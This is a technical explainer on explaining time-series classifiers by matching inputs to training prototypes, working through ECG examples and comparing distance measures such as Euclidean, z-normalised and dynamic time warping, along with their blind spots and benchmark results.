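# Explaining time-series inputs by matching them to typical training patterns

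## What a match to a training pattern is meant to explain

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, usually at equal intervals, such as the voltage across a patient's chest, the vibration of a pump, or a city's half-hourly electricity use. A series that records several quantities together is multivariate, and each quantity is called a channel. Hospitals, factories and grid operators use models that learn from past recordings, called training data, and then sort new recordings into classes or forecast what comes next. Most of these models return a label or a number without a reason. One way to supply a reason is to show the reader a pattern in the training data that the new input resembles.

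Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, used a small example: a single heartbeat from an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. The input has one channel with 125 readings per second and lasts at most a second and a half, so it contains fewer than 190 numbers. A convolutional neural network, which slides small learned filters along the trace, assigns the beat to one of four classes: normal, supraventricular ectopic (an extra beat that starts above the ventricles), ventricular ectopic (an extra beat that starts in them) and fusion (a normal and an ectopic beat merged). After training on 81,123 beats, the network classified 98.3% of 20,284 further beats correctly. This figure makes the network look better than it is, because 89.3% of the beats in the data are normal.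 The network classified only 70.4% of fusion beats correctly, which make up 0.8% of the data, so its average accuracy is little help to a doctor judging one unusual beat.

Each beat here is a segment, a contiguous stretch of a longer series. Other papers call this a "subsequence" or "patch", or a "window" when the length is fixed. The beat's embedding is a list of 32 numbers, the activations of the network's last hidden layer. Suresh and colleagues computed the embedding of every training beat. For a new beat, they found the 50 training beats at the smallest distance from it, where distance is a number that grows as two items differ more. The doctor saw the classes of those 50 beats and their overlaid traces.

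Those 50 are actual beats from the training data. A prototype does a similar job, but it is one pattern that stands for many training segments, so a new beat is compared with perhaps ten patterns instead of eighty thousand.

### Which pattern, and whether any

A match usually shows only which known pattern a segment resembles most. People tend to assume it also shows that the segment does resemble a known pattern.

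A search for the nearest prototype always finds one, even when every prototype is far from the input. The heartbeat data originally had a fifth class, "unknown", which Suresh and colleagues left out. If their network receives one of those beats, or a burst of noise from a loose electrode, the search still returns 50 neighbours, each with one of the other four labels. All 50 may be normal beats, but that agreement doesn't show how far they are from the input.

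The same thing can happen inside a classifier. Suppose it has a prototype N for normal beats and a prototype V for ventricular ones, and turns the distances to them, $d_N$ and $d_V$, into shares that add up to one:

$$\text{share of N} = \frac{e^{-d_N}}{e^{-d_N}+e^{-d_V}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d_V-d_N)}}$$

An ordinary beat at distance 1 from N and 3 from V gets a share of 0.88 for N. A burst of noise at distances 20 and 22 also gets 0.88, because the share depends only on the difference between the two distances. Any later step that uses only the shares will treat the noise and the heartbeat alike.

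In *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series*, Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2026) built a classifier, ConceptTime, around this point. It predicts from shares computed in much this way, and separately keeps each segment's distance to its nearest prototype. That distance measures whether the prototypes can describe the input at all, which is different from the classifier's confidence in its chosen class and cannot be recovered from the shares alone.

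Suresh and colleagues instead displayed the neighbours in rank order without their distances, reasoning that a distance between embeddings means nothing to a physician. The reader therefore has to judge by eye whether the input beat resembles its neighbours. If the overlaid traces coincide with one another and with the input, the training data cover beats of this kind. If the traces scatter, the reader can't tell from the display whether the training data hold few such beats or the network has learned the wrong features and retrieved the wrong neighbours.

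A beat can also be typical, in the sense that it lies close to patterns common in the training data, and still have an uncertain class. In one example, 30 neighbours were supraventricular and 20 were normal, and some of the normal ones followed nearly the same curve as the input. Some of this uncertainty arises because the physicians who labelled the beats had also seen the beats before and after, which the network is not given, so nearly identical traces sometimes have different labels. A typical beat is not necessarily healthy either, since a textbook ectopic beat is typical of ectopic beats. Someone also has to choose how far from the known patterns an input must lie to count as atypical.

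### What a highlighted stretch leaves out

The more familiar way to explain such a model is feature attribution, which scores each reading in the input for its contribution to the output. Colouring the trace by these scores produces a saliency map. For an ectopic beat, the map might colour the tall central spike, which cardiologists call the QRS complex. This shows the reader where the evidence was, but not whether the spike's height, width or lateness mattered.

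Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, noted that methods for showing which part of an image a classifier focuses on do not show which known cases that part resembles. Gee, Garcia-Olano and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Deep Classification of Time-Series Data with Learned Prototypes*, made the same criticism of class activation maps, a common kind of saliency map. Displaying similar training examples makes the resemblance easier to see. One participant in the heartbeat study remarked that a ventricular ectopic beat should have a broad QRS spike, and that all the similar examples had one.

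The gap matters less in a photograph. Highlighting a bird's beak is almost an explanation by itself, because the viewer can name the beak. A lay reader has no name for a highlighted tenth of a second of voltage. Schlegel, Oelke and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time Series Classification*, call time series "typically less intelligible to humans" than images and text, and *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) also treats them as the more abstract kind of data. The components of a signal also add together, whereas objects in a photograph hide one another, so a single reading can combine a heartbeat, a breath and mains hum.

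Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, showed the difficulty with a network they wired by hand, so they knew what it computes. Its inputs are cosine waves with a frequency of about 1 Hz in class one and about 4 Hz in class two. One filter lets through frequencies below 2.5 Hz, another lets through those above, and the network measures how much signal gets past each. They applied integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a neutral baseline to the input. When applied to time points, the method marked moments at regular intervals along the wave. No single moment has a frequency, so a reader could study the marks for a long time without working out the rule. When applied to frequencies, the method marked the 1 Hz component for class one and the 4 Hz component for class two, which matches how the network separates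 the classes.

So attribution can work on signals if someone picks the right units first. Matching needs less preparation, because anyone can see the likeness when the fast wave is shown beside a fast wave from the training data. But the two waves may also have the same height and starting point, and the match alone doesn't show which shared property the network used. Attribution marks a location in the signal but doesn't show what pattern mattered there. A model can provide both, as the image classifier of Chen and colleagues does by marking a part of the picture and showing the known part that it resembles.

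*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) reported that most of the saliency methods it examined worked on images but generally failed on multivariate time series. The saliency maps were readable when the same data was reshaped into one channel, but harder to interpret with two or more. The single-channel heartbeat is therefore an easy case. According to *CoLaX* (2026), research has since moved from scoring single time points towards explaining whole subsequences. This brings attribution closer to the units that matching uses.

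### Real examples, averages and parts

*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) warns that the word "prototype" is overloaded. The paper uses it to mean a pattern very close or identical to something in the training set. Others use it to mean an average, which may not look like any real example. If two heartbeats spike at different moments, their average has two spikes of half the height, unlike any real heartbeat. A network can also generate the pattern. *Towards Explainable Deep Clustering for Time Series Data* (2025) describes models that decode the centre of each cluster of embeddings into an artificial series, which people can then inspect or match to real ones.

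Chen and colleagues avoided invented patterns through projection, which replaces each learned prototype with the embedding of the nearest training patch of its class. Each prototype can then be shown as a real patch, though that patch may not be representative. Gee and colleagues found that where classes overlap, learned prototypes can move to the outer edge of the data and represent extreme cases. They added a penalty during training to spread the prototypes out.

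Prototypes also differ in how much of a series they cover. *ProtoTSNet* (Małkus, Bobek and Nalepa, 2025) notes that some papers use the word for a full-length series and others for a subsequence. A full-length prototype supports the claim that two whole recordings look alike, while a subsequence supports the narrower, often more useful claim that two stretches do. In *Time Series Shapelets*, for example, Ye and Keogh (2009) traced the leaf outlines of stinging nettles and a lookalike plant as one-dimensional series. Comparing whole outlines hardly beat guessing, because insect bites obscured the small differences between the species. A short segment where the stem joins the leaf did separate them, because the angle there is almost 90 degrees in the nettle and shallower in the other plant.

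Cutting a stretch out of a time series removes its context. Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that a flat stretch is expected after a quiet interval but may be alarming after a spike. Once cut out, the two stretches look identical.

### Built in or added afterwards

A model is ante hoc explainable when the explanation is part of how it computes its answer, whereas a post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a finished model. Prototypes can be used in either way, and *From Confusion to Clarity* (2025) compares one method of each kind. In the post hoc method, an autoencoder (a network that compresses a series and reconstructs it) supplies prototypes for any existing classifier without changing it. In the ante hoc method, the classifier uses its own prototypes to make its decision.

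In the heartbeat study, Suresh and colleagues used the majority class among the 50 neighbours as the prediction, so the prediction was based on the neighbours. If they had instead shown the same 50 beats next to the network's original output, the screen would have looked much the same, but the network would have made its prediction without using the neighbours.

Li and colleagues object to post hoc methods because it may be easy to produce several convincing but contradictory explanations of one decision, none of them the actual reason. Narayanan and Bergen (2024), in *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences*, cite a comparison in which a series of post hoc methods gave inconsistent explanations of the same climate network. Post hoc methods do have a practical advantage, since a hospital can add one to the model it already runs. Building prototypes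 into the model makes its explanations faithful in one respect, because the distances shown are the ones the model used. However, the matched segments may not look alike to a person, because the model usually compares embeddings while the person compares curves.

The idea began with nearest-neighbour classification, which gives a new series the label of the most similar stored one. In 2009, Ye and Keogh still found this method very difficult to beat, but it did not show why a series belonged to its class. They tried to supply the reason with shapelets, short segments whose distance to a series best separates the classes. Li and colleagues then put whole-image prototypes inside a neural network, and Chen and colleagues followed with ProtoPNet, which compares parts of images. Gee and colleagues applied Li's design to ECG, breathing and speech recordings, and Małkus and colleagues adapted ProtoPNet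 to series with many channels.

For a new recording, the method runs as follows:

1. **Cut** the recording into segments, for instance one per heartbeat.
2. **Compare** each segment, or its embedding, with every prototype, and record the distances.
3. **Match** the segment to the nearest prototype, and show the two together.
4. **Judge** from the nearest-prototype distance whether the segment is typical or atypical.
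5. **Predict** a class or a future value from the similarity scores, which rise as the distances fall.

A model must be trained before it can match inputs to typical patterns. *Prototypes as Explanation for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2023) describes the common steps for neural networks as learning a representation, learning prototypes within it and predicting the class. These steps don't include judging whether the match is good enough, so a classifier that follows them exactly will assign a class even to the signal from a loose electrode.

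## Measuring how alike two stretches of signal are

Every later step of the method works on distances, and researchers have proposed more than a dozen ways to compute them. Two of these measures can disagree completely about the same pair of segments, as a made-up pulse of six readings shows. Let the prototype be

$$P = (0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0)$$

and suppose that five new segments arrive:

- a **late copy**, (0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0), which is the same pulse one step later;
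- a **flat line** at P's mean, 2/3 throughout, such as a stuck sensor might produce;
- a **long peak**, (0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 0), which stays at the top twice as long;
- a **ripple**, which is P divided by 100;
- a **raised copy**, which is P with 1 added to every reading.

Most people would probably call the late copy the same pulse and the flat line no pulse at all.

### Comparing reading by reading

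The Euclidean distance between two segments x and y of length m compares the first reading with the first, the second with the second, and so on:

$$d(x,y) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{m}(x_i-y_i)^2}$$

P and the late copy differ by 0, 1, 1, −1, −1 and 0. The squares add up to 4, so the distance is 2.00. For the flat line, the squares add up to 3.33, so the distance is 1.83. By this measure, the stuck sensor's flat line is closer to P than a copy of P that is one step late.

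A misplaced peak adds to the sum twice, once where only P has the peak and once where only the copy does. With a flat line through the middle, the peak adds to the sum only once, where P has it. The same holds for longer signals. If two unrelated segments of length m have the same mean and variance σ², the expected squared distance between them is 2mσ², but from either one to a flat line at the mean it is mσ².

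### Setting aside level and height

The raised copy has exactly P's shape, yet its Euclidean distance from P is 2.45, the largest of the five. If the level of a signal means nothing, for example because an electrode drifts, one can subtract each segment's mean before computing the distance. The result, called the zero-mean Euclidean distance, is 0 for the raised copy.

Z-normalisation also divides by the standard deviation. With means μ and standard deviations σ, the distance becomes

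$$d_z(x,y) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\frac{x_i-\mu_x}{\sigma_x}-\frac{y_i-\mu_y}{\sigma_y}\right)^2} = \sqrt{2m\,(1-r)}$$

where r is the correlation between the two segments. The second form follows because the squares of a z-normalised segment always add up to m, and the products of two such segments add up to mr, so the sum of squared differences is m + m − 2mr. Akbarinia and Cloez (2019), in *Efficient Matrix Profile Computation Using Different Distance Functions*, use an expanded version of this form to update the distance quickly as a window slides along a series. Since m is fixed, ranking segments by z-normalised distance is the same as ranking them by correlation.

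P and the late copy have a correlation of 0.4, which gives a distance of √(12 × 0.6) = 2.68. The ripple has a correlation of 1 with P, so its distance is now 0, even though it is one hundredth the height of the pulse and may be only electrical interference.

Whether that is a fault depends on what the height means. Park, Chiang and Milani (2025), in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, built a detector that compares segments with learned normal patterns using either the zero-mean or the z-normalised distance. They recommend the first where amplitude is meaningful and the second where anomalies are mainly differences in shape. In one of their example recordings, of rainfall in a Canadian town, more than 4 mm in an hour is labelled anomalous. Under z-normalisation, a drizzle and a cloudburst that rise and fall in the same way would look identical. Park and colleagues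 choose the distance for each data set by its performance on validation data. That is sensible for detection, but it means that whether height can ever be a reason for calling a segment atypical depends on a validation score, and a person reading the result wouldn't know which distance had been used.

Akbarinia and Cloez give an example in which z-normalisation hides an anomaly. They computed a matrix profile, which lists each segment's distance to the most similar other segment in the series, so that high values point to unusual stretches. An anomaly near position 500 stood out with the plain Euclidean distance but disappeared with the z-normalised one.

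Their other objection concerns constant segments, which are common in recordings of idle machines. The standard deviation of a constant segment is zero, so z-normalisation divides zero by zero. Software needs a convention for this case, and a natural one is to replace the segment with zeros. Its distance to any z-normalised segment is then √m, which is 2.45 for P. The late copy is at a distance of 2.68, so the flat line is again the closer match. Under this convention, a flat line is closer to the prototype than any segment whose correlation with the prototype is below 0.5.

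Conversely, z-normalisation can make similar segments look far apart when they are nearly constant. For example, (0.01, 0, 0, 0.01, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.01, 0, 0, 0.01) are two quiet stretches with a trace of noise. Their plain distance is only 0.02, but their correlation is −0.5, so their z-normalised distance is 4.24, which is larger than any of the distances from P above. Dividing by a tiny standard deviation amplifies the noise to the size of a pulse.

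The effect is easy to estimate for longer segments. If two segments contain the same underlying shape with variance s², plus independent noise with variance n², their correlation is about s²/(s² + n²), and so

$$d_z \approx \sqrt{2m\,\frac{n^2}{s^2+n^2}}$$

In a stretch of 100 readings, a pulse might have variance 1 and the sensor noise variance 0.01. If each stretch is rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, two noisy copies of the pulse are about 1.4 apart in Euclidean distance, while two quiet stretches that contain only noise are about 14.1 apart. A system that treats large distances as signs of trouble would therefore flag the quietest parts of the recording first.

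### Letting time stretch

Dynamic time warping (DTW) addresses timing. Instead of comparing the third reading only with the third, it may match one reading with several neighbouring readings of the other series, as long as the matches never run backwards and leave no reading out. Among all such alignments it finds the cheapest. Serrà and Arcos (2014), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Similarity Measures for Time Series Classification*, give the usual calculation, which fills a grid with one row per reading of x and one column per reading of y:

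$$D_{i,j} = (x_i-y_j)^2 + \min\{D_{i-1,j},\; D_{i,j-1},\; D_{i-1,j-1}\}$$

The grid starts with $D_{0,0}=0$, and every other cell in row 0 and column 0 is set to infinity. Each remaining cell $D_{i,j}$ holds the lowest cost of aligning the first $i$ readings of $x$ with the first $j$ readings of $y$, so the last cell holds the lowest cost of aligning both in full. Serrà and Arcos use that total as the distance. This report uses its square root, which is on the same scale as the Euclidean distance.

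For P (down the side) and the late copy (along the top), the grid is:

| | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | **0** | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | **0** |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 2 | **0** |

The bold cells show the alignment with the smallest total difference. P's first zero matches both zeros at the start of the copy, the two pulses match reading for reading, and P's last two zeros both match the copy's final zero. The distance is therefore 0.

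The long peak also has a DTW distance of 0 from P, because P's single reading of 2 matches both of its 2s exactly. Two series have a DTW distance of 0 whenever removing consecutive repeats makes them identical. P, the late copy and the long peak all reduce to 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, and so would a pulse that stuck at its maximum for a minute. Unrestricted warping can therefore hide a difference in duration even when that difference separates a healthy signal from a dangerous one, as with the broad spike of a ventricular heartbeat.

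Z-normalising first changes this result, though mostly as a side effect. The long peak has a higher mean and a larger standard deviation than P, so its normalised readings no longer equal P's, and its DTW distance from P rises from 0 to 1.17. The late copy's distance stays at 0.

DTW also does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so two segments can be further from each other than the sum of their distances to a shared prototype. Being close to the same prototype is therefore weaker evidence that two segments are alike than it would be under the Euclidean distance.

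#### Limits on warping

The usual safeguard is a warping window, which allows matches only between readings at most ω steps apart. A window of zero gives the Euclidean distance. Researchers first introduced these limits to stop a small part of one series from mapping onto a large part of the other. The limits don't help with P, because the late copy and the long peak each need a window of only one step.

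In *The Influence of Global Constraints on Similarity Measures for Time-Series Databases*, Kurbalija, Radovanović and colleagues (2014) looked for the window that gave the fewest classification errors on each of 46 data sets. On average it was about 4% of the length of the series, which would be 0.06 seconds on a 1.5-second heartbeat trace. This window was chosen for classification accuracy, but using it in an explanation implies a medical claim that a delay of up to 0.06 seconds makes no difference.

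#### Soft-DTW

The minimum in the recursion causes a problem for neural networks that learn their prototypes, because the best alignment can switch abruptly when a reading changes slightly. Soft-DTW replaces the minimum with a smooth version:

$$\min{}_{\gamma}(a,b,c) = -\gamma \ln\left(e^{-a/\gamma}+e^{-b/\gamma}+e^{-c/\gamma}\right)$$

As γ approaches zero, the smooth minimum becomes the ordinary minimum. With a larger γ, all alignments contribute, and those with the smallest total differences contribute most, so training can adjust a prototype in small steps. However, the result no longer behaves like a distance. If the three neighbouring cells all hold 0 and γ is 1, the smooth minimum is −1.10, and comparing P with itself gives a soft-DTW value below zero. A soft-DTW value of 0 therefore does not mean that two stretches are identical.

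### Differences that can never count

The table gives the distance from P to all five segments under each measure, with DTW applied to the raw readings.

| Segment | Euclidean | Zero-mean | Z-normalised | DTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late copy | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.68 | 0 |
| Flat line | 1.83 | 1.83 | undefined | 1.83 |
| Long peak | 1.41 | 1.15 | 1.46 | 0 |
| Ripple | 2.42 | 1.81 | 0 | 2.42 |
| Raised copy | 2.45 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

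Which of the five is least like the normal pulse depends on the distance measure. The raised copy is farthest from it under the Euclidean distance. The late copy is farthest under the zero-mean distance, and also under z-normalisation if the flat line is assigned its conventional distance of 2.45. The ripple is farthest under DTW, while the late copy is a perfect match.

The differences that a measure scores as 0 matter most, because no threshold, however strict, can make them a reason for calling a segment atypical. Choosing DTW excludes small differences in timing and duration in advance, and choosing z-normalisation excludes differences in level and height. These may be excellent choices, since a patient's electrode can drift and hearts speed up. But an explanation that shows an input beside its nearest prototype, with a caption such as "98% similar", doesn't show which differences were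 excluded. The display usually also draws the two curves rescaled and aligned, which hides those same differences from the reader.

A caption could state the choice in one line, for example "same shape, allowing delays up to 0.06 seconds and ignoring height". A developer can check the caption by taking a real prototype, changing one property at a time by a known amount, and tabulating the distances as above.

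### Simple shapes, long segments and sampling rates

The flat line's success against the late copy is an extreme case of a bias towards simple shapes. The more peaks and wiggles two segments have, the more chances they have to be slightly out of step, and each mismatch adds to the total. A smooth hump avoids most of those penalties. As Serrà and Arcos describe, Batista and colleagues proposed a correction in 2011 that estimates a series' complexity from the differences between consecutive readings:

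$$c(x) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}(x_{i+1}-x_i)^2}$$

One correction multiplies the distance by the larger complexity divided by the smaller. P and the late copy both have complexity 2, so their distance stays at 2.00. The flat line has complexity 0, so the ratio is infinite and the line is ruled out as a candidate. Noise also raises complexity by adding differences between consecutive readings, so the correction increases the distance between a clean copy and a noisy copy of the same heartbeat.

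Euclidean distance also depends on the number of readings. Suppose a new recorder samples the same signal twice as often, so that every reading of P and of the late copy appears twice. The sum then has twice as many terms and the distance rises from 2.00 to 2.83, so a threshold set on the old recorder would be wrong on the new one.

Dividing the distance by the number of readings overcorrects. The shorter version scores 2.00/6, or 0.33, and the longer one 2.83/12, or 0.24, so the longer version now looks closer. Dividing by the square root of the length gives 0.82 for both. Linardi, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Matrix Profile Goes MAD*, tested these options on two industrial-style signatures that they shortened to many different lengths by dropping readings. The plain distance favoured the short versions, and the distance divided by length strongly favoured the long ones. With the square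 root, the distance stayed almost constant across all lengths. Their motivating case was a washing machine, whose power signature unfolds more slowly on a cold day because the water takes longer to heat.

Adjusting a DTW total for length is less straightforward, because the number of matched pairs depends on the alignment. Serrà and Arcos tried adjusting the total for the alignment, but in preliminary tests this classified no better and sometimes worse. The duration of a warping window set in steps also depends on the sampling rate. Ten steps last 0.08 seconds at 125 readings per second and 0.04 seconds at 250.

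### Several channels

Anyone comparing signals with more than one channel has to decide whether to warp the channels together or separately. Suppose a monitor records two channels in which the pulse P normally appears at the same moment, but in a new input the second channel's pulse comes one step late.

Warping each channel separately aligns each one perfectly, so the total distance is 0. If both channels must share one alignment, the mismatch between two time points is summed over the channels, and no alignment brings the total below 4. The distance is then 2.00, the same as with no warping. Separate warping erases delays between channels, which are the signal of interest in some applications, as when a pulse takes longer than usual to travel from the heart to the wrist. Shared warping keeps those delays, but a harmless lag in one slow sensor then makes every input look unusual.

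The channels also need a common scale. Otherwise, a channel with large values, such as pressure in pascals, outweighs a channel in millivolts. Z-normalising each channel solves this but brings back the problem of quiet segments, because a disconnected lead that carries only faint noise then counts as much as the lead with the heartbeat.

### Distances that crowd together

A segment of 1,000 readings is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and distances between points in such spaces can be nearly equal. For example, the correlation between any two z-normalised segments of pure noise is close to zero, with a typical deviation of about 1/√m. The formula above then gives a distance of about √(2m), with a typical deviation of about 0.7 whatever the length. Distances are therefore around 14.1 ± 0.7 for 100 readings and 141 ± 0.7 for 10,000. The nearest neighbour of a long noise segment is barely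 closer than the furthest, so being the "most similar training example" means very little.

Distances between real signals crowd together less than distances between noise series, because consecutive readings in a real signal depend on each other. A smooth heartbeat of 190 readings, for example, varies in far fewer than 190 independent ways. Some crowding remains, though. The average squared distance from one series to all the others equals its squared distance from the centre of the data plus a term that is the same for every series, so series near the centre are slightly closer to the others on average. This hardly matters when other distances differ a lot, but when they crowd together, it can determine which series is the nearest neighbour.

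The result is a "hub", a series that is the nearest neighbour of many others. Serrà and Arcos cite 2010 work by Radovanović and colleagues, who found that these matches are usually wrong, and that correcting for hubs improves classification on some data sets and seldom harms it on others. In explanations, one training heartbeat may appear as the evidence for hundreds of quite different patients. Each patient's doctor sees a plausible match and cannot tell that the others received the same one. Counting how often the system returns each training example would reveal the hubs.

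### What the large comparisons found

Researchers have mostly judged distance measures by nearest-neighbour classification, counting how often a series and its closest training series belong to the same class. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2010) did this in *Experimental Comparison of Representation Methods and Distance Measures for Time Series Data* for nine measures and several variants on 38 data sets, which they z-normalised first. The data came from an archive at the University of California, Riverside, that then held nearly all publicly available labelled time series.

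No measure was the most accurate on every dataset. On the Trace dataset, Euclidean distance misclassified 36.8% of series, while unrestricted DTW misclassified only 1.6%. On a set of ECGs, Euclidean distance misclassified 16.2% and DTW 22.1%, although a warping window reduced DTW's error to 15.3%. On daily curves of Italian electricity demand, Euclidean distance again had a lower error rate than DTW (4.0% against 6.7%), perhaps because the hour of a peak helps to classify these curves and warping discards that information.

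The advantage of warping also shrank as the training data grew. Wang and colleagues generated two artificial data sets known for their distorted timing and enlarged the training set from 50 series to 6,400. DTW was clearly better at first, but the difference was no longer statistically significant at 400 series on one data set and at a few thousand on the other. With enough training examples, some stored series already has its peak in the right place, so no warping is needed. An ordinary desktop computer using DTW found the nearest of 6,400 series in under a second, which contradicts the old complaint that DTW is too slow.

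Serrà and Arcos then compared seven measures on all 45 data sets in the archive as of March 2013. They split each data set into three parts, trained on two and tested on the third, and repeated this 20 times. They chose each measure's settings using only the training data, and tested whether the differences between measures could be due to chance.

| Measure | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
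| Time-warped edit distance | 2.29 |
| DTW | 3.00 |
| Minimum jump costs | 3.04 |
| Edit distance on real sequences | 3.42 |
| Euclidean | 4.40 |
| Fourier coefficients | 5.07 |
| Autoregressive coefficients | 6.80 |
| Random numbers | 7.99 |

The top four all allow some flexibility in time, and the winner was significantly better than the rest. The time-warped edit distance resembles DTW but penalizes this flexibility. It adds a penalty λ whenever it skips a reading, and a penalty, scaled by ν, that grows with the time gap between matched readings. When both penalties are small, the late copy of P gets a distance of 2λ + 10ν and the long peak gets 2λ + 6ν, whereas DTW gives 0 for both. The user sets λ and ν, and so controls how much differences in timing and duration count against a match.

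Its lead is an average over 45 very different data sets. It had the lowest error on 20 of them, and on one set of fetal ECGs its error was 10.8%, against 10.6% for plain Euclidean distance. Serrà and Arcos also found that the archive's standard split into training and test data sometimes gave a different ranking from their repeated splits, so small differences in older papers should be treated with caution. Neither comparison included the neural networks now used for much of this work, so they provide evidence about the measures but little about the best classifier today.

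### Why accuracy does not establish resemblance

Nearest-neighbour accuracy is a fair way to judge similarity measures for classification, and Wang and colleagues describe it as a direct reflection of how effective a measure is. But an explanation shows a person a particular training example, and accuracy hardly tests whether that example was the right one to show, so the most accurate measure may not be the one that best captures likeness.

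For every series in 46 data sets, Kurbalija and colleagues found the nearest neighbour under unrestricted DTW, then narrowed the warping window step by step and recorded when the neighbour changed. With the window at zero, more than half of the series had a new nearest neighbour in 40 of the data sets, and more than 90% did in seven of them. But on average only about 22% of the new neighbours belonged to a different class from the old ones. The average error rate rose from 14.0% with unrestricted warping to 16.0% with none.

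In one artificial dataset of three simple shapes, switching between the two measures changed the nearest neighbour for over 90% of the series, but only 1% of those changes altered the class. The measures are nearly interchangeable for classifying that data, but they would show almost every user a different example as an explanation. At most one of the two examples can be the closest likeness, and we can't determine which from classification accuracy.

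A deliberately crude measure shows why. It defines the distance between two segments as the difference between their largest readings. If one class consists of pulses of height 2 and the other of pulses of height 1, nearest-neighbour classification with this measure would be perfect. But the distance from P would also be 0 to the long peak, to a square wave of height 2, and to any burst of noise whose largest reading was 2. A measure can achieve high accuracy by using whatever separates the classes in the data at hand, even if that is a single feature.

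Published accuracies can also make a measure look better than it is. To show how, Wang and colleagues invented a measure they named the Arbitrarily Naive Algorithm. They turned the four letters of an animal's mitochondrial DNA into the numbers 0 to 3 and used them to weight the readings in a Euclidean distance, with the letter A giving a weight of zero. They then shifted the DNA string one letter at a time, trying more than 16,000 positions, and reported the position with the best test result. On 20 data sets, the measure was consistently better than the plain Euclidean distance, often by a wide margin.

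The example shows that a measure with no connection to likeness can produce a table of improved accuracies when the position is chosen after seeing the test results. It doesn't show that DNA weights would work on new data. The same problem affected a real measure, whose developers had reported that it beat DTW on nine of 20 data sets. When they repeated the experiment at the request of Wang and colleagues, choosing settings only from the training data, DTW won every time.

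Nearest-neighbour accuracy also depends only on the order of the distances. Replacing every distance d with d/(1 + d) leaves each series with the same nearest neighbour, so the accuracy doesn't change. But the replacement shrinks distances of 10 and 1,000 from a prototype to 0.91 and 0.999, almost eliminating a gap that might have separated an odd heartbeat from a loose electrode. The contests test how well a measure finds the closest pattern, but not whether its distances can show that no pattern is close.

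These contests do not show which properties of a signal a person or a model relies on. A cardiologist may care about the width of a spike and not its height, which only tests with cardiologists can establish, and a neural network compares embeddings that may preserve neither. If a network has learned to identify ectopic beats by their width, a DTW match displayed beside its output can classify the beat accurately and still ignore differences in width, the one property the network used.

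## Cutting a series into segments and choosing representative ones

A monitor produces one long series, and the way it is cut into segments determines which patterns a search can find. Heartbeats are easy to segment because software can locate each tall spike and cut around it. A pump's vibration often has no such landmark, so the usual method is a sliding window, which takes the first w readings as one segment, moves forward one reading, takes w readings from there, and repeats to the end of the series. A series of n readings gives n − w + 1 windows. Half an hour of ECG at 125 readings per second has 225,000 readings, which gives 224,876 one-second windows.

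Neighbouring windows share all but one of their readings, so they nearly always look alike. In *On the clustering behavior of sliding windows*, Alexeev, Luo and colleagues (2025) calculated how similar windows are in a random walk, a series in which each reading adds an independent random step to the one before. If the steps have variance 1, the expected squared distance between two windows is the window length times the number of readings between their starts. A search for the most similar segment will therefore tend to return the same stretch shifted by one reading. This trivial match explains nothing, because every stretch of a smooth signal has one.

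The window's length also matters. Suppose a sensor records the pulse P = (0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0) over and over. A window of three readings can hold the rise or the fall but never the whole pulse. A window of twelve always covers two full periods, so it describes the rhythm as much as the shape. A window of six is the right length, but the starting point still matters. If the first cut falls just before a pulse, cutting the series every six readings gives P each time. If it falls two readings later, every segment is (2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1), which splits the pulse between its two ends. The Euclidean distance from P to that segment is 3.16, larger than P's distance to a flat line at zero.

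ConceptTime, a classifier by Abeywickrama and colleagues, places segment boundaries where the signal becomes hard to predict. A sliding window uses every possible starting point, so none has to be chosen, but a pulse then produces a separate segment for each position it takes within the window.

### Clustering every window

With hundreds of thousands of windows, the obvious next step is to group them and show one typical pattern per group. The standard tool is k-means. It starts with k centres, often chosen at random, assigns each window to the nearest centre, and replaces each centre with the average of its windows. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

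In 2005, Keogh and Lin claimed that clustering all the sliding windows of a series is meaningless. Towards Data Science's *Don't make this mistake when clustering time series data* describes their test. They clustered the windows of a real series and those of a random one, and found similar centres although the data had nothing in common. Their measure of meaningfulness compares the average distance between sets of centres that k-means finds from different random starts on the same series with the average distance between sets from different series. If clustering captures something about the data, the first average should be much smaller. With sliding windows the two were about equal, so you couldn't tell from the centres which series they came from. The problem disappeared when Keogh and Lin clustered whole, separate series.

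Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. Number the readings $x_1$ to $x_n$ and let N = n − w + 1 be the number of windows. Apart from those near the two ends, every reading appears in w windows: once in first place, once in second place, and so on to last place. The average of all windows at position j is therefore

$$\bar{c}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=j}^{j+N-1} x_i$$

Moving from one position to the next drops one reading from this sum and adds another, so any two positions of the average differ by at most (w − 1)R/N, where R is the difference between the largest and smallest readings in the series. For the half-hour ECG, this is less than 0.06% of R, so the average window is almost flat.

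Each k-means centre is the average of the windows in its cluster, so the average of all the centres, weighted by cluster size, must be the same flat line. If one centre has a spike at its fortieth reading, the others must together dip there by enough to cancel it. There is no reason to expect real heartbeats to cancel out in this way.

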